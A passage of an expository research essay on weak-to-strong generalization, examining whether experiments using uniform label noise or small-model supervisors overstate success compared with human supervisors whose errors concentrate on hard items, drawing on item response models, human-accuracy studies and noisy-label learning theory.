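# Do weak-to-strong experiments with uniform label noise overstate success when human errors fall on hard items?

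## Weak supervisors, strong students and three kinds of label error

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable machine-learning model learns from the labels of a less capable source and becomes more accurate than that source. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, study it because the usual method of steering language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback, depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. Developers ask people to rate a model's answers and then train the model towards the answers with high ratings. Nobody can reliably rate a million lines of intricate code, so a model that writes such code would have to learn from ratings that are often wrong.

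Studying that case directly requires a model that outperforms its human supervisors and an independent way to know the right answers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) instead used a small model in place of the human and measured how much of a large model's ability the small model's labels could bring out.

How well a small model can stand in for a human supervisor depends partly on which items it gets wrong. A human is likely to make most mistakes on hard items. If the wrong labels in an experiment fall elsewhere, such as on randomly chosen items, the large model may have an easier task than it would with human labels, and the experiment would then overstate success.

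### The experiment, step by step

The weaker source of labels is the supervisor, and the stronger model that learns from them is the student. For a task with known answers, the experimenters do four things:

1. They train the supervisor. They take a small pretrained model, one that has already learned from a large body of text, and finetune it (train it a little further) on half of the dataset, with correct labels.
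2. They have the supervisor label the other half, which it has not seen. Some of these labels are wrong, and nobody corrects them.
3. They finetune the student, a much larger pretrained model, on the supervisor's labels alone.
4. They finetune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with perfect supervision.

They then score all three models on test items against the correct answers. In the 2023 language tasks, the supervisor's labels were "soft", meaning the student was trained on a probability, such as 0.7 for "yes", whereas a person would usually give only an answer. So the student also learned how confident the supervisor was. In chess, it was trained only on the supervisor's preferred move.

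The usual score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (strong ceiling − supervisor accuracy)

A PGR of 1 means the student did as well as if it had learned from correct labels, and a PGR of 0 means it did no better than its supervisor. Later researchers have largely kept the procedure and the score, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) restates them in nearly the same form.

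Burns and colleagues ran one of their smaller experiments on image classification. The supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, which was 56.6% accurate. The student was a simple classifier on top of DINO, a network that had learned from images without any labels. It reached 60.7% accuracy when trained on AlexNet's labels and 63.7% when trained on correct ones. The PGR is therefore (60.7 − 56.6) / (63.7 − 56.6) = 4.1 / 7.1, or about 0.58. With a larger version of DINO, the student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, so the PGR fell to 0.42 although the student was more accurate. Readers need the three accuracies as well as the PGR, because when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is only 7.1 points, a single point of student accuracy changes the PGR by 0.14.

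*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) explains how a student with, say, 60% accuracy can learn from a supervisor with 70% and reach 75%. Its explanation is that the two models know different things, so the student can combine what the labels teach with what it already knew. Burns and colleagues describe the process as elicitation, in which a large pretrained model already has most of the knowledge the task needs and the labels only have to show it which task to do. On either account, the student must somehow avoid learning the supervisor's mistakes along with the task. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student learns the components of the error that it can represent and may filter out the rest. Two supervisors with the same accuracy can therefore improve the same student by quite different amounts.

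### What the 2023 experiments found

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They tested three kinds of task: 22 language datasets turned into yes-or-no questions; chess puzzles, where the model predicted the best first move; and reward modelling, where it predicted which of two chatbot answers a human rater preferred.

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, but by very different margins. According to the paper's introduction, plain finetuning of GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap on the language tasks. Adding a confidence loss, an extra training term that rewards the student for making confident predictions of its own, raised this to nearly 80%. In the results section, however, the median PGR for plain finetuning is about 25% with the smallest supervisor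 and the largest student, and nearly 80% with the confidence loss. The 80% should probably be quoted with the 25%, since both come from the same pair of models.

Results were weaker in chess. The PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when the gap between supervisor and student was small, but for a given supervisor it fell as the student grew. In reward modelling, plain finetuning usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This is the most worrying of the three results, because reward modelling is the task closest to how developers train assistants. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain human supervision would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

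OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the paper, says that the large model generalized correctly "even to hard problems where the small model failed". Those problems were hard for the small model, so the claim leaves open whether a student would also succeed on problems that are hard for a person.

Small models still supply the labels in recent work. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes experiments at the AI company Anthropic with a supervisor of about half a billion parameters and a student of four billion. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and got a PGR of 0.23 at best. A team of AI agents then searched for better methods and reached 0.97. When the researchers tried one of the agents' top methods on a production-scale model, the gain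 was half a point, which was within the noise. A PGR near 1 can evidently depend a good deal on the models and data used, even when the supervisor is a model rather than a human.

### Uniform noise, small-model error and human error

The simplest way to make a bad supervisor is to take correct labels and change some of them at random. Under uniform noise, with K possible labels and an error rate of ε, each item keeps its correct label with probability 1 − ε and receives each wrong label with probability ε/(K − 1). *Noise Models in Classification* calls this "noisy completely at random" because the chance of a wrong label doesn't depend on the item's class or on anything else about the item. A common refinement lets the chance depend on the class, so that trucks are mislabeled as automobiles more often than as frogs, but a blurred truck and a sharp one are still equally likely to be mislabeled.

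Unlike uniform noise, a small model's errors depend on something in the item, such as an unfamiliar word, a long chain of reasoning or a misleading surface cue. Burns and colleagues call the errors in their labels "instance-dependent" and describe them as much harder to deal with than uniform noise. They also caution that chess puzzles, whose difficulty ratings come from human players, can be easy for humans but hard for models, or the reverse. This is a reason to doubt that a small model's errors fall on the same items as a person's.

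Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) studied human error directly, though on a modest task. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, they paid online workers to label the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny images in ten classes, with three workers labeling each picture. They then sorted the pictures of each class into five clusters by appearance and counted the wrong labels in each cluster. For comparison, they generated artificial errors at the same average rates for each class but without regard to the picture. The two sets of counts differed far more than chance allows, which indicates that the workers' mistakes did not depend on the class alone.

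The error rates that Wei and colleagues report allow a rougher check. A single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time. If mistakes were independent and equally likely on every picture, about 44% of pictures would have had at least one wrong label among their three. The actual share was 40%, so the mistakes are mildly concentrated on the same pictures. Part of that concentration may arise because some classes are harder than others.

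None of this evidence quite establishes that human errors rise with difficulty. "Instance-dependent" means only that the chance of error varies from item to item. When a person supervises a stronger model, the concern is difficulty-dependent error, a special case in which the chance rises as items get harder. Wei and colleagues think their workers erred more on misleading or ambiguous pictures, but they offer this as an explanation of how networks behaved while training on the labels, and they did not measure difficulty separately. Their workers also earned only three cents for every ten pictures, and most people can recognize the images, so some of the mistakes must have come from haste rather than from the limited competence that causes an expert's errors on problems that are too hard for him.

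The 2023 reward-modelling experiment does not fill this gap either. Its supervisor was still a small model, and the experiment treated human raters' preferences as the correct answers. Any mistakes the raters made therefore went into the ceiling and the test set, where the experiment could not detect them.

### Two questions in one

The headline figures above, from the well-known 2023 results, all come from labels produced by small models, not from uniform noise. Burns and colleagues use random flips only in their appendices, chiefly as a contrast, and call error patterns of that sort "very disanalogous" to the human errors they ultimately care about.

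Whether weak-to-strong experiments overstate success is therefore a separate question for uniform noise and for small-model error. If uniform noise greatly overstates the method's success, that would discredit experiments with random label flips but would not affect the 2023 headline figures, which used labels from small models. To cast doubt on those figures, or on the newer ones from Wen and colleagues, a critic has to show that students overcome small-model errors more easily than human errors.

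Burns and colleagues raised this second possibility. They wrote that today's weak models may make different types of errors from humans trying to supervise superhuman models, and they named two ways their set-up differs from the real problem. The first is how easily the student can imitate its supervisor. A future model will have read a great deal of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say. Trained on human labels, it might learn to predict the person's verdict, including the mistakes, and never give its own better answer. A large model has had no comparable practice at predicting a small one, so this failure may be easier to avoid in the experiments than it will be later. Burns and colleagues accept that this may inflate their results.

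The second is pretraining leakage. The students had probably already seen many of the tasks, at least indirectly, in human-written text, which may have made their knowledge unusually easy to draw out. The image experiment with AlexNet partly addresses this concern, since DINO was pretrained without labels and still recovered around half of the gap. But leakage is a separate problem from where the label errors fall. It could raise the PGR whoever supplied the labels, and an experimenter could remove it entirely without learning anything about human mistakes.

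Later work tends to adopt the assumption along with the method. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) says that in the standard framework a weak model "simulates human supervision". *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), which proposes ways to filter or down-weight doubtful labels, is more cautious and lists the subjectivity and variability of human labels among the problems its methods may not fully address. Burns and colleagues had suggested checking the assumption directly by having third-graders label the data and seeing whether the results were similar.

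### What it means to overstate

Here, an experiment overstates success if its PGR is higher than the PGR that human labels with the same overall error rate would give. The error rates must match because human labels might otherwise produce a lower PGR merely by containing more mistakes, regardless of where those mistakes fell.

Holding the error rate fixed also gives the PGR the same denominator for both sets of labels, because the supervisor accuracy is the same and the strong ceiling does not depend on the supervisor. The overstatement is then the difference between the two students' accuracies divided by that denominator. In an invented example, the supervisor is right on 70% of items and the ceiling is 90%. A student trained on labels with uniform noise reaches 85%, a PGR of 0.75. If the same student reaches only 76% when trained on human labels with the same error rate, its PGR is 0.30,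 and the first experiment overstated the PGR by 0.45.

The student in that example still beats its human supervisor by six points, so a method can be useful even when its results are overstated. The difference could also be negative. If human mistakes were harder for a student to learn than a small model's, the published figures would be too low.

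## How a supervisor's error rate rises with difficulty

Under uniform noise, wrong labels are as common on easy items as on hard ones. To judge how far a human supervisor departs from that, we need to describe how a person's error rate changes with difficulty. Educational testing has a standard tool for this, the item response model, which gives the chance of a correct answer based on the person's ability and the item's difficulty. Test designers use it to place candidates and questions on one scale. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to data labelling, treating labellers as candidates and the items they label as test questions.

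### The formula

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- θ, the ability, is how capable the supervisor is at this kind of labeling.
- b, the difficulty, is how hard the item is, on the same scale as θ.
- a, the discrimination, is how sharply accuracy changes as difficulty passes the supervisor's ability.
- c, the floor, is the chance of a correct answer on an item far beyond the supervisor's ability.

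The simplest version of the model, which dates from 1960, fixes a at 1 and c at 0, so accuracy depends only on θ − b, the difference between ability and difficulty. Each extra unit of this difference multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty leaves all predictions unchanged (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026, *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*), so an ability of 2 can be interpreted only relative to the difficulty of the items.

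With a = 1 and θ − b = 2, exp(−2) is about 0.135, so the fraction in the formula is 1/1.135, or 0.88. This is the supervisor's accuracy when the floor is 0, and a floor of 0.5 raises it to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.94. The table shows accuracy on harder items, calculated the same way, alongside that of a supervisor with uniform noise.

| θ − b | Accuracy, floor 0 | Accuracy, floor 0.5 | Accuracy, uniform noise with 25% errors |
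|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (well within ability) | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 0 (at the limit of ability) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| −2 (well beyond ability) | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

If the three kinds of item are equally common, the supervisor with a floor of 0.5 and the supervisor with uniform noise are both 75% accurate overall. On the hardest items, though, the supervisor with the floor is wrong 44% of the time, compared with 25% for the one with uniform noise.

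Uniform noise is the case a = 0. The exponent is then zero for every item, so the fraction is always 1/2 and P(correct) = (1 + c)/2 regardless of ability or difficulty. Setting c to 0.4 gives 30% errors; here c only sets the error rate and has nothing to do with hard items. Crowdsourcing researchers, including Meir, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) in *Efficient Online Crowdsourcing with Complex Annotations*, call this the one-coin model. When a is very large, the curve becomes a step, so the supervisor gets everything below a certain difficulty right and performs at the floor on everything above it.

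Between these extremes, the error rate grows fastest where difficulty equals ability. If s is the fraction in the formula, accuracy changes with θ − b at a rate of a(1 − c)s(1 − s). This rate peaks at a(1 − c)/4 when s = 1/2, which happens at θ = b. For a = 1, the peak is 25 percentage points of accuracy per unit of difficulty with a floor of 0, and 12.5 points with a floor of 0.5. On items that are much easier or much harder for the supervisor, a small increase in difficulty barely changes accuracy.

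The error rate is (1 − c)(1 − s), so raising the floor c reduces the error rate by the same factor at every difficulty. Two supervisors who differ only in c therefore make the same share of their mistakes on hard items, but the one with the lower c is wrong more often on those items, and may be wrong more than half the time when the other is not.

### What average accuracy hides

Suppose 90% of the items in a dataset are easy, with θ − b = 2, and 10% are hard, with θ − b = −2. With a = 1 and a floor of 0.5, the supervisor's overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.56, or about 90%, and nearly half of its errors fall on the hard items. An experimenter who knew only the overall accuracy might imitate the supervisor by flipping 10% of the correct labels at random. The resulting labels would be wrong on about 10% of the hard items, while the real supervisor is wrong on 44% of them.

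Meir and colleagues describe a starker case, in which a worker always recognizes items of one class but is right only half the time on items of another. If the classes are equally common, the worker is 75% accurate overall, the same as a worker with 25% uniform noise. The arithmetic would be the same for a worker who is always right on easy items and right half the time on equally common hard ones.

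Average accuracy also depends on the mix of easy and hard items. With no change in ability, the supervisor in the 90% example would score 75% on a dataset with equal numbers of each and 56% on one with only hard items.

This is the core of the ability-limit argument about supervising AI. As AI systems take on harder work, task difficulty b rises, while people's ability θ rises slowly if at all, so θ − b falls and their accuracy drops towards the floor. A good supervision record on current tasks would then be poor evidence of how well people can supervise harder ones.

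The argument follows from the formula, but it relies on a premise about what b measures. A supervisor has to judge an answer, which can be far easier than producing one. Someone who would never unscramble a long anagram can check a proposed solution letter by letter. Tools can also raise θ, for example when the supervisor can run a program before grading it. So the argument is strongest for tasks where checking an answer is nearly as hard as finding it and no tool helps much.

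### What decides the floor

A supervisor who has no idea and guesses evenly is right half the time when there are two possible labels and a quarter of the time when there are four. With two labels, a supervisor who guesses whenever they don't know the answer therefore has an accuracy of at least one half. Labels on the hardest items would then contain almost no information, but they would not be wrong more often than right, and extra labels for each item would still help a little. For example, if eleven people label an item independently and each has a 56% chance of being right, the majority is right about 66% of the time.

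Shared misconceptions can push accuracy below that of guessing, because people who hold the same false belief give the same wrong answer. A reversed item is one that the supervisor gets wrong more than half the time. If each of eleven labellers has a 40% chance of being right, their majority is right about 25% of the time, and adding more labellers would lower that further. A student could also learn such a mistake because it follows a pattern, unlike random errors.

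A supervisor's accuracy can fall below one half even if the supervisor has no false beliefs about the subject. Suppose a supervisor judging an AI system's answers can't tell which are correct on hard questions, but accepts 80% of them because they usually look fine. If r is the share accepted and q is the share that are correct, the supervisor's accuracy is rq + (1 − r)(1 − q). This is 74% when the AI system is right on 90% of questions, but 32% when the questions are so hard that it is right on only 20%. A guesser's accuracy stays at one half only if the guesser accepts and rejects equally often, or if right and wrong answers are equally common. A guesser who leans towards acceptance will mislabel any given wrong answer more often than not, which makes every wrong answer a reversed item.

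When experimenters simulate a human supervisor, their choice of formula can determine whether hard items are reversed (labelled wrong more often than right) or merely noisy. The simplest item response model, with its floor of 0, implies that people are almost always wrong on the hardest yes-or-no items. GLAD, a well-known alternative from 2009, implies that they are right about half the time. As Wullschleger and colleagues write it, the chance of a correct label is 1 / (1 + exp(−θ·exp(γ))), where θ is the labeller's ability and γ is larger for easier items. As an item gets harder, exp(γ) shrinks to zero and the chance of a correct label approaches one half. A labeller with positive ability never falls below one half, so GLAD produces reversed items only when the labeller has negative ability and does worse than chance on everything.

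Labels alone cannot show which formula is right. If nine of ten people answer "yes", the item may be an easy one whose answer is "yes" or a reversed one whose answer is "no". Wullschleger and colleagues face a general form of this problem because they fit their models without an answer key. In their simpler models, swapping every true label and changing the sign of every ability and difficulty fits the data equally well. They resolve this by starting from the majority vote, which is sensible for most crowdsourced data but assumes that the majority is usually right. Finding reversed items requires answers from a better source than the supervisor.

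### Measuring difficulty separately from error

Testing the model on people also requires a measure of difficulty that does not come from their mistakes. If a researcher calls items hard because people got them wrong, error rises with difficulty by construction. Krsteski and Meyer warn that difficulty estimated from successes and failures can also reflect other things, such as a task nobody could complete, an overly strict scorer, familiarity with the item or noise.

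A good overall fit is also weak evidence, because much of it can come from differences in ability rather than difficulty. Krsteski and Meyer fitted the simplest model to the results of 497 AI agents on 5,230 tasks. When they compared a random success with a random failure, the model had given the success the higher predicted chance 94% of the time. When they gave every task the same difficulty, the figure was still 72%, because more able agents succeed more often on all tasks.

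Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, list several human measures of difficulty that avoid the circularity, including the school grade at which people learn to answer a question, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, the length of the question and the number of reasoning steps. These measures are quite diverse, so a finding that holds for one may not hold for another. Hase and colleagues also start from the premise that hard data is generally noisier and more expensive to label. They support it with earlier work, including a report that people who have a PhD or are studying for one get as many as 40% of some physics problems wrong.

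### Human accuracy on harder questions

The most direct measurement by difficulty comes from a small experiment at the US Federal Reserve. In *Efficacy of AI RAG Tools for Complex Information Extraction and Data Annotation*, Botti, Haberkorn and colleagues (2025) asked three professional financial analysts to answer questions about large banks from thousands of pages of public documents. Some questions required a yes or no, others a category or an exact figure. The experiment was mainly a test of an AI tool, but the analysts answered about half of the questions, chosen at random, without it. A member of the team that compiled the original dataset then checked the analysts' answers against the team's vetted ones.

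Without the tool, the analysts agreed with the vetted answers on 66.7% of low-complexity questions, 61.3% of medium ones and 34.5% of high-complexity ones. The drop of about five points between low and medium complexity could easily be chance, but the drop between medium and high was 27 points. This pattern is consistent with errors rising faster near the limit of the analysts' ability. However, the comparison rests on 153 answers, and the set included only nine high-complexity and six low-complexity questions, so a few unusual questions could change the result.

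It is hard to tell whether the analysts' errors on the complex questions were guesses. Blind guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right and almost none of the exact figures, so there is no single chance level to compare with the 34.5%. The analysts spent four minutes per question on average, much less than the original team, so they may have made many of their mistakes because they failed to find the relevant passage. Two analysts who missed the same passage could still give the same wrong answer, for example that a bank has no policy on something.

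We can also test the formula by keeping the questions fixed and varying the ability of the people. GPQA has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, so random guessing would get 25% right. Specialists wrote the questions so that a web search would not reveal the answers. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, although they had unrestricted web access and spent more than 30 minutes on average.

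If we treat all the questions as equally hard, with a = 1 and a floor of 0.25, these figures put the experts' ability just above the questions' difficulty (θ − b of about 0.1) and the non-experts' ability about two units below it. The non-experts' gap is the same as in the bottom row of the table above, and is roughly what the ability-limit argument predicts for people supervising work outside their competence.

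The non-experts' score of 34% could reflect guessing on most questions. Someone who knew the answer to 12% of the questions and guessed on the rest would get that score, but so would a group whose members always agreed and were right on 34% of the questions. Labels on most of the hard items would be random in the first case and consistently wrong in the second. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how often different non-experts chose the same wrong option.

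Non-expert scores on the widely used "Diamond" subset of GPQA cannot be used to estimate the floor, because the questions were selected partly for non-experts' errors. The subset contains the 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts answered incorrectly.

### People checking AI answers

A supervisor of AI systems usually judges answers that a model has written. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) measured how well people do this at graded levels of difficulty. The study used five kinds of task: addition, anagrams, questions about the location and size of cities, science questions, and practical jobs such as reformatting data.

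In a first survey, the researchers asked people how likely a person would be to fail at various items. They then looked for a simple feature that tracked those expectations, such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram. They used a logistic curve to convert each feature into a score from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail. The sum 24427 + 7120 scores about 35, and an anagram of about 15 letters scores about 97. In a second survey, participants marked models' answers as correct, incorrect or avoiding the question, or said they were unsure. The participants were mostly non-experts from an online recruitment platform, and the models were released between 2020 and 2023.

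Participants often marked wrong answers as correct. These mistakes were rare enough for checking to be safe only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which Zhou and colleagues note are generally straightforward to verify. On the other tasks, no range of difficulty was safe, so people missed errors even on questions they would have considered easy. Participants also did not reject more answers as the questions got harder, although the models were wrong more often and people could recognize that the questions were difficult.

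These participants leaned towards accepting answers they could not judge, whereas even-handed guessers would have rejected half of them. Their errors resemble those of the supervisor with a fixed readiness to accept, whose accuracy falls on hard questions because the AI system is wrong more often there. The mistakes are shared in the sense that they all go in the same direction, but we can't tell from the published averages whether different participants accepted the same wrong answers.

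Experts show the same tendency, and it is stronger on some material. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) built datasets of correct and flawed solutions to difficult problems and measured how well people with relevant expertise could tell them apart. The surgery figures are for a majority vote of three clinicians.

| What the experts judged | Overall accuracy | Correct items accepted | Flawed items caught |
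|---|---|---|---|
| Python programs | 98.4% | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Sentences about Lojban, a constructed language | 92.3% | 98.8% | 86.7% |
| Arguments about whether a Python program works | 92.2% | 93.4% | 91.6% |
| Sentences about surgery | 91.1% | 91.5% | 89.7% |
| Sentences about law | 89.5% | 96.4% | 81.6% |
| Answers to medical exam questions | 57.7% | 91.9% | 44.4% |

In every row, the experts were more likely to miss a flaw than to reject something sound. The gap could be due to chance for Python programs and surgery, but it is very large for medical exam questions. The rows do not form a scale of difficulty, because the tasks differ in many other ways. For example, the programmers had to check their verdicts because they had to support them with test cases. Half of the Python items were flawed programs that Recchia and colleagues picked because GPT-4 failed to notice the bug, and the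 programmers still caught nearly all of them.

Clinicians did very poorly on the medical questions. The researchers chose 319 five-option exam questions so that about 80% of GPT-4's answers were wrong. The clinicians read GPT-4's long written answer, could search the internet, and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. The table covers the 222 questions on which at least one of two clinicians had agreed with the official key. On those, a single clinician was right 57.7% of the time. Rejecting every answer without reading it would have scored 72%, since 160 of the 222 were flawed.

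Pure guessing cannot explain this, because the clinician accepted 92% of the correct answers and 56% of the flawed ones, and someone guessing would have accepted both at the same rate. The clinician caught 44.4% of the flawed answers (95% interval 37% to 52%), so it is uncertain whether the typical flawed answer was a reversed item or close to a coin toss.

One clinician's judgments suggest that some of the mistakes came from a common cause, trusting the model's answer. This clinician agreed with the official key on 46% of the first 149 questions and with the model on 69%. The researchers then warned the clinicians that the model did badly on this set. On the remaining 170 questions, the clinician's agreement with the key rose to 58%, and agreement with the model fell to 58%. However, the questions differed before and after the warning, and the other clinicians, who shared the role of second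 judge, showed no such change.

On 97 of the 319 questions, neither of the two clinicians gave the official answer. If their mistakes had been independent, their individual error rates of about 48% and 46% would have produced about 71 such cases. The extra cases could be due to harder questions, a persuasive model answer that misled both clinicians, or an official key that was wrong or followed American practice when most of the clinicians had trained in Britain. Recchia and colleagues left these 97 questions out of the final comparison, which was reasonable given the doubts about the key. But shared mistakes would be most visible on these questions, so the published accuracy may be somewhat too high.

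A more controlled experiment shows that a persuasive style can make human evaluators less accurate. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several language models write answers under hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. Crowdworkers marked errors in the answers. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer sounded assertive. Compared with answers written without instructions about tone, the crowdworkers reported more factual errors in the cautious answers, while the researchers found fewer.

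So tone moved many crowdworkers' judgments in the wrong direction. This error is systematic, since a student could learn to predict it from the text. Hosking and colleagues did not grade their items by difficulty, so they cannot show that the effect grows on hard ones. It seems likely to, because people who cannot check a claim have little besides its style to judge it by. Crowdworkers also agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect) than about refusals to answer (0.94), which are easier to spot.

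### Errors on easy items

All the versions of the formula so far predict near-perfect labels on very easy items, but people don't label them that accurately. The Federal Reserve analysts disagreed with the vetted answer on a third of the low-complexity questions. The online workers who labeled CIFAR-10 gave the wrong label about 18% of the time on pictures most people can recognize.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) splits labeling error into three parts: the difficulty of the item, the labeller's stable tendencies, and situational noise that varies between sessions. Only the first part has to rise with difficulty. A tired labeller can click the wrong button on any item, and a strict grader may mark down easy and hard work alike.

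Studies of graders suggest that the other two parts can be large. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) reports that two people independently graded the same 171 answers from 57 quizzes, using the same detailed rubric, and gave exactly the same score about 45% of the time. If each answer has one right score, at least one grader was wrong in the other 55% of cases, so their average error rate was at least 27%. Many of these errors may be small, since a one-point difference counts as a disagreement. None of the disagreements are shared mistakes, because the graders would have agreed if they had made the same mistake. The results are not broken down by difficulty, so they do not show whether the graders disagreed more on harder answers.

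Annotators' stable tendencies can also bias their errors in one direction. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked AI-suggested labels for tables of emissions data. They were right 68% of the time when the task required them to make corrections and 66% otherwise. Annotators with a less favourable attitude to AI were more accurate, mainly because they left fewer of the system's errors uncorrected. More than half of the annotators did not answer the survey about attitudes. Among those who did, attitude to AI seems to have affected accuracy on a task with objective answers, but the result does not link this effect to hard items.

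The formula can accommodate slips if one replaces its upper limit of 1 with a lower value d:

P(correct) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With a = 1, d = 0.9 and a floor of 0.5, accuracy is 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55 at θ − b = 2, 0 and −2. If wrong answers are persuasive enough to lower the floor to 0.3, accuracy is 0.83, 0.60 and 0.37. The two supervisors have almost the same error rate on the easiest items, and uniform noise could imitate it fairly well. On the hardest items, only the supervisor with the lower floor is wrong more often than right, so it would be very hard to tell the two apart using a test of human supervisors that contains mostly easy items.

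## What a student inherits from errors on hard items

What a student learns about hard items depends largely on whether the labels on those items still favour the correct answer and on how the student relates hard items to easier ones.

### Three supervisors with the same accuracy

Suppose 70% of the yes-or-no items in a dataset are easy and 30% are hard, and the strong ceiling is 100%. Three supervisors each label 75% of the items correctly, but they make their mistakes on different items.

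- The uniform supervisor is wrong on 25% of the easy items and 25% of the hard ones.
- The coin-flip supervisor guesses on hard items and gets half of them wrong. These mistakes contribute 15 points to its overall error rate of 25%. The other 10 points come from easy items, so it gets 10/70 of those, or 14.3%, wrong.
- The reversed supervisor is wrong on only 5% of easy items, which contributes 3.5 points. The other 21.5 points come from hard items, so it gets 21.5/30 of those, or 71.7%, wrong.

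A student trains on many labels from one of these supervisors and can tell easy items from hard ones. For each kind of item, it learns the correct rule if most of the labels are right and the opposite rule if most are wrong.

| Supervisor | Easy items wrong | Hard items wrong | Student accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 25% | 25% | 100% | 1 |
| Coin-flip | 14.3% | 50% | 85% | 0.4 |
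| Reversed | 5% | 71.7% | 70% | −0.2 |

With the coin-flip supervisor, the student gets every easy item right and, on average, half of the hard ones, so its average accuracy is 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 50% = 85%. The PGR is (85 − 75) / (100 − 75) = 0.4. Single runs could differ a lot from this average. If the student applies one rule to all hard items, it learns whichever rule the labels happen to favor slightly, and its accuracy is either 100% or 70%.

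With the reversed supervisor, the student gets every hard item wrong, while the supervisor gets 28% of them right. The student is therefore less accurate than its supervisor. An experimenter who imitated this supervisor with uniform noise at the same error rate would report a PGR of 1 instead of −0.2.

With enough labels, the student's accuracy stays at 100% as the label error rate on hard items rises from 25% to just under 50%, then drops abruptly. For this student, difficulty-dependent error does harm that more labels can't fix only if the labels on hard items are no better than guesses.

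A less flexible student that had to apply a single rule to all items would do better, because it would carry what it learns on easy items over to hard ones. The correct rule agrees with 75% of each supervisor's labels and the opposite rule with 25%, so this student picks the correct rule and scores 100%, a PGR of 1, in all three cases.

A student could also give each new item the label of the single most similar training item. This student would repeat its supervisor's mistakes at the same rate, so its accuracy would be 75% and its PGR 0 in all three cases. For uniform noise, this follows from bounds that Gao, Yang and Zhou (2016) proved in *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor To Random Noisy Labels*, if there is plenty of data and every item has a definite correct answer.

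Training rewards agreement with the labels, and with the reversed supervisor this favours the wrong rule. The correct rule disagrees with 25% of that supervisor's labels, while a rule that is right on easy items and wrong on hard ones disagrees with only 12% (3.5 points from easy items and 8.5 from hard ones). A student that can tell easy items from hard ones therefore fits the labels better by learning the wrong rule. Under uniform noise, this rule would disagree with 40% of the labels, so training steers even a very flexible student away from it.

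### Labels that are still better than guesses

The 50% threshold also appears in proofs about real learning methods. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new item by majority vote among the k training items most similar to it. Gao and colleagues call an item "totally misled" if its noisy label is more likely to be wrong than right. They showed that as the dataset grows, and k grows more slowly, the classifier's error exceeds the lowest achievable error by at most the share of totally misled items. Uniform noise below 50% misleads no items, so with enough data the classifier does as well as it would with correct labels.

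Their proof assumes that similar items have similar chances of each answer and that the error rate depends only on an item's true class, so it does not directly cover difficulty. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, let the error rate vary from item to item. Suppose that the error rate on an item does not depend on which of two labels is correct, and that it never exceeds some value ρ* below one half. The rule that best predicts the noisy labels is then also the rule that best predicts the correct ones. Moreover, any classifier's excess error (its error beyond the lowest achievable) satisfies

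excess error on correct labels ≤ excess error on noisy labels / (1 − 2ρ*)

The bound depends on ρ*, the supervisor's error rate on its worst items, not its average error rate. The bound divides the excess error by 1 − 2ρ*, so 25% uniform noise at most doubles it. If the supervisor is wrong on 44% of the hardest items, as in the earlier example with a floor of 0.5, the factor is 8.3.

The guarantee assumes that errors do not depend on the correct label. It therefore does not apply to the supervisor in the earlier example who accepts 80% of the answers he cannot judge, because he mislabels wrong answers far more often than right ones.

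Some students also fail to recover from uniform noise. Cannings and colleagues simulated two overlapping classes, one containing 90% of the items, and flipped 30% of the labels at random. With enough data, the nearest-neighbour classifier came close to the lowest achievable error of 7%. Linear discriminant analysis, which fits a bell curve to each class, did not get close, no matter how much data it had. One reason is that it uses the labels to estimate how common each class is, and random flips make the 10% class look like 34% of the data.

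### The cost in labels

Even if enough labels would eventually correct the errors on hard items, an experiment may not have enough. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) gives a simple bound for majority votes. If n people label an item independently and their average accuracy is p, which is above one half, then

P(majority wrong) ≤ 2 exp(−n(2p − 1)² / 2)

Setting the right-hand side to δ, the risk of error that one is willing to accept, and solving for n gives

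n = 2 ln(2/δ) / (2p − 1)²

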